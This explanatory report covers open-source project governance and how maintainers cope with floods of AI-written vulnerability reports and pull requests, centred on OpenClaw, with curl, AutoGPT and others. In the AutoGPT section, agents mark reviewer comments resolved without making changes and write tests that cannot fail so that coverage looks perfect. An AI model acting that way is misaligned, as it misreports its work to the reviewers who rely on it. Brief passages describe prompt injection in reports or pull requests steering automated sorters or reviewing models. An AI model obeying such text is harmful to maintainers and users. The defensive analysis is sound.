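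The Agentic AI Foundation has a stronger reply, because it separates money from technical decisions. Platinum members buy seats on its board, but those seats carry no vote on MCP's code or proposals. Individuals hold the MCP roles and keep them if they change jobs. The foundation also records Technical Committee meetings and lets anyone watch them. Nalley argues that this keeps the projects from falling under "the proprietary control of a few companies".

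The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) have also tried to limit employers' influence. The proposal that created the project's current roles lists "organizational capture" as a danger, where one company gradually fills the project with its own people. Contributors therefore need two sponsors from different organisations to become members. A core maintainer who settles a dispute within a working group must not work for the same organisation as any of the parties.

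These protections get weaker towards the top. A core or lead maintainer can sponsor a new member alone, and a prospective maintainer needs only one sponsor before the core maintainers decide. There is no limit on the number of core maintainers from one company. At least three of the eight people in the core group, including both leads, have worked at Anthropic since joining the group, and others come from Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI. MCP could adopt a limit like the one on Python's council, but the two people who would have to propose it both work at Anthropic.

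An employer with a veto may still do less harm than a committee in which nobody is responsible. Anthropic has a strong interest in MCP's security, because its own products use the standard and Delimarsky has written much of MCP's authorisation design. An embarrassing flaw in MCP would also reflect badly on Anthropic. Companies' and users' interests diverge when safety has drawbacks for the company, such as a delayed feature or lost compatibility with products already on sale.

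### What these foundations cannot do

The Agentic AI Foundation cannot merge a fix into MCP, veto a release or remove a lead maintainer. According to the donation announcement, the project keeps "full autonomy" over technical direction and daily operations. LF Projects can refuse a change to the governance rules but cannot propose one. By contrast, Apache's central security team can block releases from a project that neglects its vulnerability reports. If MCP's maintainers neglected theirs, the foundation could threaten their budget or complain in public, but the rules give it no direct way to protect users.

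There are good reasons for this restraint. A founder is more likely to give a project to a foundation that will leave its maintainers alone, and board members may know little about the code. If eight companies had the power to stop a competitor's release, they might also use it for commercial reasons. But the restraint means that the neutrality these foundations practise mostly protects companies from one another and does less to protect a user whose agent runs commands without asking.

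The OpenClaw Foundation may have more power in practice, since it pays the chief architect and five other engineers. It could assign some of them to security full-time without asking Steinberger to give up anything. The Cyber Resilience Act may also push the foundation to document more. Microsoft has built a commercial agent, Scout, with OpenClaw's technology, so the foundation could well count as a steward under the Act. It would then need a documented cybersecurity policy by 11 December 2027.

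Users and contributors who object to any of this can fork the code, since OpenClaw's MIT licence lets anyone copy and change it. The project already has tens of thousands of forks, though most are probably copies for small changes or experiments. A serious rival would have to rebuild ClawHub's catalogue and persuade people to switch. One might emerge if OpenAI tried to close the project, because the whole community would notice. An unsafe default is much less likely to prompt one, because most users would not know they had it.

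## What happens when vulnerability reports outnumber the people who can check them?

OpenClaw's maintainers decide which reported flaws are real. Between 10 January and 30 April 2026 they received 1,309 reports through GitHub's private advisory system, about 12 a day. By comparison, the whole Apache Software Foundation received just over one a day in 2021.

### From arrival to advisory

The disclosure process worked as intended for a flaw that exposed OpenClaw users' access tokens through a crafted link. Researchers at DepthFirst found the flaw, OpenClaw released a fix in late January, and the details became public on 3 February, according to the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification*.

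To handle a report like this properly, a maintainer has to work out what the finder is claiming, check whether someone else has already reported it, install the affected version and try the attack. If the attack works, the maintainer must then decide whether the result is a flaw, since OpenClaw's trust model treats some dangerous behaviour as normal. A genuine flaw needs a severity score, a patch, tests of the patch, a release and finally a public advisory. A maintainer can reject a report at several of these points, but only after doing the earlier work.

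Writing a report now takes much less effort than checking one. A language model can produce several pages in minutes, with real function names and a plausible attack. A maintainer who suspects that the attack is imaginary still has to read the code or run it to be sure. Steinberger wrote on OpenClaw's blog that the team used to stop everything else for an advisory. Doing that five times a year was annoying, but "fifteen times a day breaks the process".

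If a proper check takes an hour, checking twelve reports a day, weekends included, would occupy two people full-time before anyone had fixed anything. If the project could check only ten a day, about 220 reports would be waiting after 111 days. Maintainers can prevent this backlog by spending less time on each report, but they will then misjudge more of them.

### OpenClaw's own figures

Steinberger published these totals for the 111 days to 30 April. The last column and the percentages follow from them.

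| | All reports | Rated critical | All others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received | 1,309 | 109 | 1,200 |
| Published as advisories | 535 (41%) | 14 (13%) | 521 (43%) |
| Closed as invalid | 746 (57%) | 95 (87%) | 651 (54%) |
| Neither yet | 28 (2%) | 0 | 28 (2%) |

OpenClaw's 28 undecided reports are little more than two days' worth of submissions, so it did not build up a large backlog. The greater danger is that maintainers kept up by closing some genuine reports too quickly.

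Reports with a lower rating were more than three times as likely to become published advisories as those rated "critical". The usual practice of handling the most severe reports first would therefore have sent maintainers to the least reliable ones. One reason may be that, without guidance, AI models rate everything as critical, according to *Introducing Patch the Planet*, a post by Trail of Bits, a security firm that uses such models to find flaws. Steinberger's examples of bad reports include complaints that plugins execute code and that somebody who already has the access token can do harm.

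The 87% probably overstates how often critical reports were wrong. Maintainers can change a report's severity before they publish it, so a genuine report that arrived as "critical" and was published as "high" would have moved to the last column. The 746 closed reports may also include duplicates of genuine ones, since GitHub has no separate status for duplicates.

The bigger limitation is that the project judged the reports about its own software. It benefits from a low count of real flaws, and its trust model excludes some behaviour that another project might treat as a vulnerability. Outsiders cannot read the closed reports, so they cannot check whether the 95 critical ones deserved rejection. The totals also don't distinguish reports written by AI from those written by people.

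Some AI-written reports were good. AISLE, a company that sells AI security analysis, says its autonomous system found 15 of OpenClaw's first 73 published vulnerabilities. One was rated critical, with a score of 9.4, and nine were rated high. AISLE was advertising its product, but OpenClaw had accepted and published all 15.

### What outsiders can count

*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) classified 470 advisories from 31 January to 15 April by the part of the program each concerned.

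| Part of OpenClaw | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway, through which all traffic passes | 121 | 25.7% |
| Connections to messaging apps | 119 | 25.3% |
| Rules on which commands may run | 77 | 16.4% |
| Handling of the model's tool calls | 69 | 14.7% |
| Sandbox | 39 | 8.3% |
| Skills and plugins | 28 | 6.0% |
| Text that the model reads | 11 | 2.3% |
| Other | 6 | 1.3% |

The study's 470 advisories are almost certainly published ones, since outsiders can't see the others, and that total by mid-April fits the project's own count of 535 by the end of the month. The study therefore confirms that OpenClaw accepted hundreds of flaws as real, but it can't show whether the project was right to reject other reports. The trust model also affects the breakdown, because the row for text that the model reads is small at least partly because OpenClaw closes reports that show only a prompt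 injection.

The first 73 advisories appeared over 17 days. The next 150 followed in 12 days at the end of February, while maintainers were still merging fixes for the first 73. Another 247 appeared in the next six and a half weeks.

Many of the 470 share a cause. OpenClaw had 15 separate connections to messaging apps, and each checked for itself who was allowed to message the agent. Several relied on details that senders could change. The rules on commands assumed that OpenClaw could recognise a command from its text, but an attacker can write the same command in many ways, for example by abbreviating an option. Each new spelling that got past the rules could become another advisory. A maintainer who handles reports one at a time will tend to block each spelling, when a redesign might fix them all.

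Checking reports one at a time can also understate the danger. Suwansathit and colleagues found that an attacker could combine the flaws in three advisories, each of moderate or high severity, to run commands on a user's machine without logging in. A team that dealt only with critical reports would have left all three open.

OpenClaw also receives security complaints in public. Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026), in *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,*, collected 358 public GitHub issues with OpenClaw's security label. Two people read each issue independently, a third settled disagreements, and they kept 180 that described a concrete security concern. Of those, 137 were closed and 43 were still open. The researchers also found 162 relevant posts among more than 25,000 on Reddit, many about how people had set up their own agents.

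Akhond and colleagues found evidence of a weakness in about half of the public issues, while OpenClaw published 41% of private reports. These rates can't be used to check each other, because the study did not test whether anyone could exploit the weaknesses. But its most common categories, such as faulty access control and exposure of sensitive data, roughly match those in the advisories.

### The rise across GitHub

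OpenClaw is an extreme case of a general increase. GitHub reviews many published advisories, matches them to the affected software and then alerts projects that depend on it. *Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 23 September GitHub had reviewed 10,492 advisories published in 2026, compared with 3,376 to 3,693 in each of the previous three years. That is about 39 a day, up from about ten. OpenClaw accounts for 629 of the 2026 advisories, more than any other project but only 6% of the total.

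More advisories don't necessarily mean worse software. AI tools have become much better at finding old flaws, and more projects now file advisories on GitHub themselves. These filings made up about 80% of the recent advisories in the study's comparison group, compared with 44% between July 2022 and August 2025.

GitHub's own review has kept up so far. Recent advisories waited an average of 19 days between publication and review, down from 35 days in the earlier period, probably in large part because GitHub is quicker to review advisories that projects file themselves. The work before publication, which only the project and its helpers can do, has become harder.

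Coding agents already help fix some reported vulnerabilities. Segal and colleagues found 448 advisories where the record of the fix credited an agent, most often Claude. The real number is probably higher, because crediting an agent is optional.

The same data suggest that OpenClaw is receiving fewer reports than before. If GitHub had reviewed all 535 advisories that OpenClaw published by April, it reviewed only 94 more over roughly the next five months, fewer than one a day. Steinberger also wrote that new reports had dropped significantly as the project tightened its security. However, GitHub may not have reviewed some of the 535, and published advisories could also have fallen because maintainers were rejecting more reports or publishing more slowly.

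### How a real flaw gets lost

OpenClaw closed almost seven critical reports for every one it published. A maintainer who has rejected seven alarming but worthless reports may well give the eighth less attention. Any such lapse is hard to measure, because a wrongly closed report looks like any other until somebody exploits the flaw.

Even a low error rate would matter. If OpenClaw's maintainers had wrongly rejected 2% of the genuine reports they received, about 11 real flaws would be among the 746 reports they closed. The people who found them might resubmit or publish the details in frustration, but some would give up.

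A wrongly closed report is also more dangerous than it was a few years ago, because others are likely to find the same flaw. When testers checked 97 serious findings by an Anthropic scanner, 11 repeated known problems or other findings. If honest researchers with similar tools keep finding the same flaws, attackers can presumably find them too. An attacker could also submit junk reports to keep maintainers busy, with almost no effort.

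A working exploit helps a maintainer recognise a real report quickly. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation said that an AI report with one attached is "basically job done for an engineer as you can verify it right away" (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*). Steinberger prefers a slightly broken report that reproduces the flaw to a perfectly formatted one that doesn't. But projects that required an exploit would lose reports from people who can see a missing check but can't build an attack.

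### Why curl stopped paying

curl, the data-transfer program, had a small team and an obvious incentive for people to send it bad reports. It paid a bug bounty for each genuine vulnerability. Reporters who used AI could submit guesses at almost no cost and collect money if one turned out to be right.

In July 2025 curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, described the effect of too many reports as "death by a thousand slops". Each report occupied three or four of the security team's seven members for between half an hour and three hours each, and only about one in 20 of that year's reports had been genuine. If three people spent an hour on each report, the team would have spent about 60 hours for every real flaw. Most of the members were volunteers with only a few hours a week for curl. The project ended its bug bounty in January 2026.

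Ending a bug bounty would give reporters less reason to submit guesses, but honest researchers would also lose their pay, and some would look elsewhere. OpenClaw's experience suggests that money is only part of the problem, since the project had no budget for bounties in early 2026 and the reports came anyway. Steinberger explains this by saying that every CVE number against OpenClaw is a "career trophy".

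AI-written reports have also improved a great deal since curl's decision. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) cites an academic test in which language models found under 20% of vulnerabilities at the beginning of 2025 and more than 85% in 2026. The company says maintainers now get high-quality reports where they used to get mostly slop. Anthropic sells the models, but Arapov, who received its reports at OpenSSL, likewise called the AI reports of about 18 months earlier "appalling" and the recent ones as good as people's, sometimes better.

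This improvement makes it hard to judge whether ending the bounty worked. Bad reports at curl may have fallen because the reward is gone or because models got better. Meanwhile, a team that receives more genuine reports has fewer reports to reject and more bugs to fix. In June 2026 curl accepted outside help with both tasks as one of the first members of a programme called Patch the Planet.

### Checking reports before maintainers see them

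OpenAI and Trail of Bits launched Patch the Planet on 22 June 2026. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes how security engineers first ask a project's maintainers where they want help, then use OpenAI's models to search for flaws. Before any maintainer sees a finding, the engineers reproduce it, compare it with the project's documentation, remove duplicates and correct its severity. They also write patches, and the maintainers decide whether to use them.

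One of the programme's tools uses a model to look for variants of a flaw that a project has already fixed. Each candidate has to pass two automatic checks for false positives and another for duplicates, and then a person confirms it by hand. OpenAI considers the manual step essential because its models still produce many false positives.

The first week covered 19 projects, including curl, Python and the Go programming language. Trail of Bits reported hundreds of bugs and 64 public pull requests, 37 of which maintainers had merged by the time of its post. It also filed 51 public issues, and 19 of them already had a fix. At aiohttp, a Python library for web traffic, the maintainers wrote and merged eight fixes within hours of a private report. This suggests that a well-checked report can remove much of the delay when maintainers are available.

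Patch the Planet may be hard to extend. Trail of Bits committed its entire security research organisation to the "initial surge", and just over 30 projects had joined when it published its post. By comparison, GitHub's reviewed advisories concern more than 7,700 repositories. OpenAI could also end the programme when its priorities change. Both companies benefit if the programme looks successful, and neither has compared the participants with similar projects that got no help.

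For maintainers without such help, Trail of Bits recommends automating the search for duplicates first. Even simple AI tools do this well if they compare the lines of code identified in each report. False alarms and incorrect severity ratings are harder to catch. The most effective remedy was project-specific documentation, such as a list of what an attacker can and can't control. This sharply reduced false positives at pyca/cryptography, a widely used Python encryption library. OpenClaw's maintainers similarly cite its security policy when they close bad reports. However, an attacker could use prompt injection in a report to make an automatic sorter approve or bury it.

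Trail of Bits also audited OpenClaw under Patch the Planet. The audit confirmed 24 vulnerabilities (two high severity, 16 medium and six low) and produced 27 private advisories, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an AI-written summary of the project's own account. The project has fixed everything that needed action. The auditors used OpenAI's Codex to search for vulnerabilities and then reviewed the results themselves.

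Several of the flaws involved permissions that changed or disappeared during an operation. For example, an agent partway through a long task could keep using access that its owner had revoked. In other cases, a check approved one resource but the program then acted on another. Code reviewers tend to miss flaws like these.

The audit found no critical flaws, which is mildly reassuring about the 95 critical reports that OpenClaw had closed. If many of those had been genuine, careful auditors would probably have come across some of the same flaws. But the audit examined the code after months of repairs, and there is no sign that the auditors reopened the closed reports. OpenAI, which ran the programme, also employs Steinberger and donates to OpenClaw's foundation. Someone independent could test the closures directly by rechecking a random sample of the closed reports, which would cost much less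 than an audit. If a sample of 100 contained no errors, the true error rate would probably be below 3%.

### Anthropic's unchecked reports

Anthropic has run into the same limit on human checking while searching for vulnerabilities. By 2 November 2026, its models had found 37,966 possible vulnerabilities in open-source software, according to its public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them, about one in six, and judged 94.2% of those to be valid.

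That rate is far above the 41% of OpenClaw's reports that led to an advisory, but the standards differ. Anthropic counts a finding as valid if the bug is real, even if the project already knows about it or considers it outside its threat model. OpenClaw would close many such reports.

By the same date Anthropic had sent 5,087 findings to 680 projects, 3,225 of them directly, without outside review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. Maintainers had responded to 3,635 reports and, as far as Anthropic knows, fixed 629, about one in eight of those sent. Many reports are recent and patches take time, so the share should rise, but fixing is clearly much slower than finding. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* explains that the company considers how many reports a project already has when deciding whom to contact.

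In October 2026 Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that sends its models' reports straight to projects that sign up, with no human review. Before the launch, professional testers examined 97 findings from 48 projects that an early version had rated high or critical. They found that 85 met Anthropic's standard for disclosure, 11 were genuine duplicates and one was invalid. This is a good result for unchecked AI reports, although Anthropic chose the test and published the outcome. The company acknowledges that the scanner can exaggerate severity or misunderstand what a project assumes about security. Maintainers can correct for this by specifying in advance which inputs to distrust and how to rate a flaw.

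Cornelißen (2026), in *OSS Scanner*, objects that the service solves Anthropic's problem by leaving maintainers to check the reports, and that whether it helps them depends on how much time they have. The service's terms partly address this objection, since projects choose to join, can pause the reports at any time and face no 90-day deadline before publication unless Anthropic later validates a finding. But according to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026), the service is meant for teams that already keep up with verified serious reports, and brand-new projects usually don't qualify. It therefore offers little to a fast-growing agent framework in its first months, the stage at which OpenClaw was receiving 12 reports a day.

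Better filtering would have reduced OpenClaw's workload in the spring by a little more than half, but the maintainers would still have had 535 genuine reports to handle in 111 days, or nearly five a day. Steinberger wrote that the team shipped fixes quickly "even when fast hurt" and knowingly broke some things for people who ran OpenClaw on a single machine, most of whom would never have faced those attacks.

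## What happens when code changes outnumber the people who can review them?

OpenClaw went from about two pull requests a week in December 2025 to 3,400 a week by February 2026, on top of the vulnerability reports. *A statistical study of PRs opened on openclaw/openclaw* (Bathija, 2026) found that maintainers merged about 48% of pull requests before the surge and fewer than 9.3% after it. Bathija works for Greptile, which sells AI code review and reviews OpenClaw's pull requests, so the company benefits if projects decide they need such tools.

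One contributor submitted 106 pull requests in a single day, typically three seconds apart. Many submissions from different people duplicated one another. More than ten people tried to add the same search service, and six separately fixed the same bug, two of them under identical titles 94 minutes apart. Bathija suggests that people who use the same few coding agents end up with the same ideas. A maintainer still has to compare the six versions and choose one.

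### Why reviewing costs more than writing

A coding agent can write a change in minutes, but someone at the project has to work out what it does, whether it is correct and whether the project wants it. At ten minutes each, reviewing 3,400 pull requests would take 14 people a full working week. If the project merges a change, it also has to maintain the code long after the contributor has left. GitHub's *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?*, an interview with AutoGPT engineer Nicholas Tindle, gives this maintenance burden as the reason maintainers may reasonably close a working pull request and write their own version.

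Before AI, writing a plausible change took effort, which discouraged careless submissions and gave maintainers some evidence about the contributor. Robles and German (2026) argue in *You can contribute if you* that AI has weakened this evidence, because a model can write the explanation, the tests and the replies to reviewers as well as the code.

Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 people with code review experience, most of whom had reviewed more than 20 AI-written pull requests. About 78% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common, and 26% called low-effort AI submissions from newcomers a major problem.

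Survey respondents also rated how likely they were to accept a change without further explanation if it passed the automated tests. The table shows the share who answered "likely" or "very likely".

| Kind of change | Written by a person | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk clean-up | 86% | 74% |
| Documentation | 85% | 67% |
| Reorganising code without changing what it does | 52% | 20% |
| Performance | 23% | 12% |
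| Complex new feature | 12% | 8% |
| Login and other security-sensitive code | 8% | 5% |

The gap between the columns is probably overstated, because the question about AI always came second and asked specifically about explanation from a human. The bottom row is more reassuring, since hardly anyone would approve security-sensitive code without scrutiny, whoever wrote it. But people may be less strict in practice, since maintainers in Siddiq and colleagues' study closed agents' changes to security configuration faster than any other kind.

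Review records suggest that each AI-written change takes only a little more work to review than a human-written one. Rahman and colleagues cite an analysis by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-written code than on human-written code. They also cite Duma and colleagues, who found that many AI-written pull requests got no review. For OpenClaw, a 12% increase in work per change would be small compared with the growth from two changes a week to 3,400.

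Maintainers therefore gain most by reducing the number of changes they have to read. This helps security only if they spend the saved time on dangerous changes, or if the method also makes those changes easier to notice.

### AutoGPT's gates

When Tindle spoke to GitHub in May, AutoGPT had about 150 open pull requests, many of them written by agents. Tindle welcomes agent-written pull requests that meet the project's conditions, since outsiders are paying for the computing.

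The team began with better guidelines and a wiki, but agents did not read them. It then put instructions in files beside the code, because agents read what is in the folder where they are working. Copilot and Codex ignored the files written for Claude, so the team moved the rules into AGENTS.md, a file name that many agents recognise. It also wrote skills, which an agent can load from anywhere in the project when a task matches their description. At first the team added too many instruction files, and agents did worse because they attended to irrelevant ones.

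AutoGPT requires every pull request to follow a template and warns that it will close any that don't. It built a program to close them, but the warning alone was enough to make agents comply. People sometimes ignore the template, and Tindle treats them more kindly because the omission suggests a human author. Anyone could fake that sign of human authorship by telling an agent to skip a section.

The template's request for a test plan is worded to prompt the agent to load another skill. The agent then installs a browser (with permission), starts the application and tries out the change. Automatic checks block merging until the tests run enough of the code, which is 80% for server-side code. An agent whose pull request is blocked usually writes the missing tests. However, coverage measures how much code the tests run, not whether they check anything useful. One of Rahman and colleagues' respondents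 complained that AI-written tests often check things that cannot fail, while making coverage look perfect.

AutoGPT requires contributors to sign a licence agreement. To sign, they must log in to GitHub through a browser on a separate site, which agents do badly and most owners don't want them to do. If nobody signs within a week, AutoGPT closes the pull request and invites the contributor to sign and reopen it. This brings a person back into the process, but that person need not have read the code. This requirement will also become less effective as agents get better at using browsers.

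Some agents marked reviewers' comments as resolved without changing anything. AutoGPT's instructions now require an agent to fix the problem, record the fix, and reply with a link to that change before closing the comment. This gate helps security review more than the others. If a reviewer notices a missing permission check, an agent can't close the comment without linking to a fix or visibly breaking the rule. A maintainer still has to open the link, because an agent could cite a change that doesn't solve the problem.

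Tindle told GitHub that AutoGPT almost never gets broken pull requests any more. It now gets ones that "work but don't fit the roadmap", which Tindle considers a much better problem. Tests now cover part of the reviewers' job, but people still have to decide what belongs in the project. That decision affects security because every added feature gives attackers more code to target. The feature behind Log4Shell worked as its author intended and would probably have passed all of AutoGPT's checks.

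The evidence for the gates is one engineer's account. GitHub's article gives no figures for AutoGPT's backlog, merge rate or vulnerabilities before and after.

The gates have also created some security work. AutoGPT once had an agent explain each failed check, which at first required storing another powerful credential in the project's build system. The team found a safer way to run the agent, then turned it off because its comments were a nuisance. The instruction files contain only ordinary text, but they need protection like any other sensitive path, since anyone who can change them can influence every agent that later works on the code.

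### How OpenClaw handles its pull requests

OpenClaw's maintainers put more effort into rescuing imperfect submissions. Steinberger calls them "prompt requests" and told GitHub that a transcript of the contributor's conversation with the agent is "incredibly valuable". The transcript shows how the contributor arrived at the change, and screenshots show that somebody tried it. The maintainers don't mind who wrote the code if the contributor has thought about how the feature affects the rest of the project.

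A transcript could show a security reviewer, for instance, that a contributor told the agent to remove a permission check because it was causing errors. But transcripts take time to read and may contain private information, and a dishonest contributor could edit one or leave out the revealing part.

When a submission contains a good idea in poor code, OpenClaw's maintainers often rewrite the code themselves and merge it. This avoids several rounds of comments, particularly with contributors who can't program. But the person who approves the final version has written some of it, so it gets no independent review unless another maintainer looks at it.

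Two bots reduce the queue before maintainers read it. Barnacle follows fixed rules and uses no language model. According to OpenClaw, it may label, comment on or close a pull request that has an empty description, lacks evidence that it works, contains unrelated changes, or comes from someone with more than 20 open pull requests. It never runs the contributor's code, so a malicious submission can't attack it that way.

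The other bot, ClawSweeper, uses OpenAI's Codex to review issues and pull requests. OpenClaw's *clawsweeper* describes the process:

1. A scanner searches the submission for leaked passwords and keys. If the scan fails or finds something it can't classify, the review stops.
2. Codex reads the submission and related items for up to ten minutes. It has no power to change anything on GitHub.
3. ClawSweeper stores a report with its decision and evidence, and posts a comment that it updates after later reviews.
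4. If the report proposes closing the item, an ordinary program checks that the reason is on an approved list and that nothing relevant has changed since the review.
5. The program closes the item if it passes those checks, and otherwise leaves it open.

The approved reasons include duplicates, changes that the project has already made, and abandoned drafts. ClawSweeper also proposes closing pull requests of more than 50,000 changed lines before any model reads them, unless a maintainer has accepted the size. Another rule, off by default, addresses AutoGPT's problem. It can close a pull request for a feature that works and has good evidence if no maintainer has confirmed that the project wants it.

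These rules cut volume, but none of them detects vulnerabilities. Codex's review may find some, and ClawSweeper labels issues that need a security decision, but the limits on what ClawSweeper can do matter more for safety. OpenClaw describes a favourable review as "supporting evidence, not maintainer approval", and has retired the commands that let the bot repair and merge changes automatically. A prompt injection hidden in a pull request might produce a flattering comment or a proposal to close someone else's work, but the reviewing model could not merge anything.

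ClawSweeper's coverage has gaps. It automatically reviews maintainers' own pull requests only if they were opened after 15 October 2026. Each pull request gets one automatic review, and any further review must be requested, so code that the author adds afterwards may go unnoticed. In July OpenClaw also retired a service that reviewed individual commits, which had no successful runs in its last month.

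The gaps matter because OpenClaw merged 519 pull requests a day in the autumn, up from at most about 45 a day during the February surge. If the 32 people who were active on its access roster in May shared the autumn's work equally, each would handle about 16 pull requests a day. That allows half an hour for each one in an eight-hour day, with no time left for writing code, checking vulnerability reports or anything else. Many of these changes probably get much less human attention than that.

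### Projects that restrict or refuse outside code

Some projects limit who may submit changes instead of sorting everything that arrives. Since June 2026, GitHub has let projects cap how many pull requests someone without write access can have open at once (GitHub, 2026). Maintainers can exempt people they trust. A cap would have stopped the contributor who submitted 106 pull requests in a day, but it doesn't control what each change contains, and one person can open several accounts. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* describes plans to exempt people automatically based on an earlier merge, the age of their account or their membership of an organisation. Exemptions based on merges could be abused, since contributors to OpenClaw have already copied other people's work to inflate their merge records.

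Maintainers of the game engine Godot call review their largest bottleneck. Newcomers can fix bugs and improve documentation, but anyone with three or fewer merged pull requests needs permission before submitting a new feature or a major reorganisation of the code. This helps a little with security review as well as volume, since reviewers are more likely to miss flaws in changes that spread across many folders.

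pi, a coding agent that became popular partly through OpenClaw, closes all issues and pull requests from new contributors automatically. Shen, in *Counter-intuitive Designs in the pi project*, explains how newcomers can get past this. Maintainers look through the closed issues every day and reopen the good ones. If a maintainer replies "lgtmi", a variant of the common abbreviation for "looks good to me", the project stops closing that person's issues. The reply "lgtm" unlocks pull requests too. Two violations of the rules lead to a permanent ban.

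pi also closes issues submitted from Friday to Sunday and does not put them in Monday's queue, so that its maintainers get a break. Anyone with an urgent problem can use the project's chat server. An important bug reported on a Saturday could get lost, although exhausted maintainers would also lose some. The unlocking rule has a weakness for security because it applies to a person. Somebody who earns an "lgtm" with a sensible bug report can then submit changes to any part of the code, though a maintainer still has to merge them.

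SQLite, a database program, accepts bug reports but no outside code. The drawing tool tldraw also refuses outside pull requests, and its developers ask why a maintainer would want somebody else to write code if writing it is the easy part. MacManus (2026) reports in *PRs NOT Welcome* that Flue, an agent framework, closes every outside pull request and converts it into an issue or a discussion. The maintainers then decide what to build and use their own agents to build it.

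Vercel, a web hosting company, has gone furthest in using its own agents on the AI SDK, its open-source toolkit for AI applications. In late June, the project had more than 1,000 open issues and almost 800 pull requests. Vercel set up separate agents to reproduce a bug, fix it and review the fix before a person merges it. Four weeks later, the company said these agents were writing 25–35% of merged pull requests and closing 70–80% of issues. Vercel engineer Lars Grammel argues that the team can learn to trust its own setup by seeing which kinds of bugs it fixes well, but can't do the same for hundreds of strangers' agents.

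Refusing outside code removes the most direct way for a stranger to insert malicious code. Maintainers still need to review changes, though, because their own agents now write them and make mistakes. Attackers can also still submit bug reports, and a prompt injection in one could mislead the agent that writes the fix. At Astro, a web framework by the creator of Flue, the person who reported a bug confirms that the proposed fix works before a maintainer looks at it. This check is efficient when the report is honest, but useless if an attacker wrote it.

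### What contribution policies say

Most projects with written rules on AI contributions allow them. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, searched 2,000 popular GitHub repositories, found policies in 245 of them, and added those of 36 other well-known projects and organisations. Of the 281 policies, 83.3% permit or encourage AI-written code and 14.9% forbid it. About two thirds require a person to do something substantial, such as understanding and testing the change, and 48.8% require contributors to disclose AI use.

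These policies are very new. In a separate sample of 92 files devoted to AI rules, projects had created 84 in 2026 and had already revised about half. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, had earlier found that 78% of 118 policies allowed AI. Projects therefore do not seem to be moving toward refusing AI, although the two samples differ too much to establish a trend.

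Of the 188 penalties and other countermeasures that Hora and colleagues found, almost half consist of closing pull requests quickly, a fifth are bans on users, and 14% exclude agents that act without supervision. Several projects exclude OpenClaw by name. The maintainers of llama.cpp, a program for running language models on ordinary computers, tell any such agent to stop and delete the project from its list of targets. OpenClaw, by contrast, describes AI-written pull requests as "first-class citizens".

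Robles and German studied why projects adopt their rules on AI contributions. Of the 209 projects they examined, 42 prohibit these contributions and 34 allow them under conditions that the projects justify.

| Reason | Prohibit AI (42) | Regulate AI (34) |
|---|---|---|
| Burden on maintainers | 34 | 30 |
| Quality and correctness | 33 | 34 |
| Copyright and licences | 24 | 9 |
| Trust and conversation between people | 15 | 14 |
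| Certifying who wrote the code | 15 | not listed |
| Learning by contributors | 14 | 12 |
| Ethical objections, such as energy use | 8 | not listed |
| Security | 3 | not listed |

All 34 projects that regulate AI require contributors to understand what they submit. Only three projects gave security as a main reason for their rules. Some of the concern about quality surely covers vulnerabilities, but most of these rules exist to protect maintainers' time. Half of the sample comes from a list compiled by volunteers that includes many projects hostile to AI, so the proportions don't represent open source generally.

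Several projects, including NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, accept AI-written code but forbid AI-written bug reports. Tests can show that code is wrong, but somebody has to try to reproduce a reported bug to find out that it doesn't exist. Only one project, the database DuckDB, explicitly distinguishes between fixing a bug and adding a feature. Its maintainers reason that a reviewer can check a fix against the bug, while a feature requires judgement about design. A similar rule would suit AutoGPT, whose remaining problem is features that work but that its maintainers don't want.

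Under a disclosure rule, reviewers know to be careful but have no more time or knowledge. Some of Rahman and colleagues' respondents proposed rules that would help security review more directly. When asked what they would change in their team's guidelines, 26 of 171 wanted risky changes to go to a particular person or group. One of them wanted any AI-written change to login, permissions or secrets sent to somebody responsible for that code. Another 57 wanted evidence suited to the change, such as a plan for undoing a database change. These rules would add work for a few qualified people, so a project would need to reduce the volume of other changes to make room. The survey did not test whether these proposals catch more flaws.

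### Why projects still want newcomers

According to Bathija, first-time contributors to OpenClaw had 8.2% of their pull requests merged, compared with 18.6% for people who had submitted more than five. Refusing all newcomers would therefore have spared the maintainers about 11 unwanted changes for every one they would have merged. However, Vincent Koc told GitHub that many of the successful first-time contributors were not developers and had used an agent to fix a specific problem they had. Since most of the program's users can't code, those changes reveal faults that the maintainers might never encounter themselves.

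The programming language Zig takes the opposite approach and bans all AI contributions, citing the interests of newcomers. Its maintainers see a newcomer's first contribution as a chance to train somebody who may later help run the project. If a model wrote the code, the reviewer's advice teaches nobody. OpenClaw and Zig disagree mainly about what a first contribution is for. A programming language needs a few people with deep knowledge, while OpenClaw has more to gain from thousands of users who each report or fix one annoyance.

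Rahman and colleagues' survey cites a study by Pinto and colleagues, from before coding agents became widespread, which found that casual contributors made up 49% of contributors to popular projects but wrote only 1.7% of the commits. This suggests that a project that turned them away would lose little code but many possible future maintainers. Reviewer overload may already be turning some away. Afroz and colleagues, also cited in the survey, estimate that one-time contributors' merge rate is about 18% below what it would otherwise have been.

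Newcomers matter for security because contributors are the most likely source of future reviewers. XZ Utils had so few helpers that its maintainer came to depend on an attacker. But that attacker began as a newcomer submitting small, useful patches, so welcoming people and giving them authority need to be separate decisions.

Reviewers in Rahman and colleagues' survey mostly preferred to welcome newcomers conditionally. Of those surveyed, 56% said that when they suspect a low-effort AI submission, they require the contributor to demonstrate understanding first, and only 13% said they close work that looks like unedited AI output. More than 80% gave a lot of weight to a professional response to feedback and to evidence of testing, compared with 23% for an active GitHub profile. These signals are harder to fake than a profile, but a model can now write a courteous, well-informed reply.

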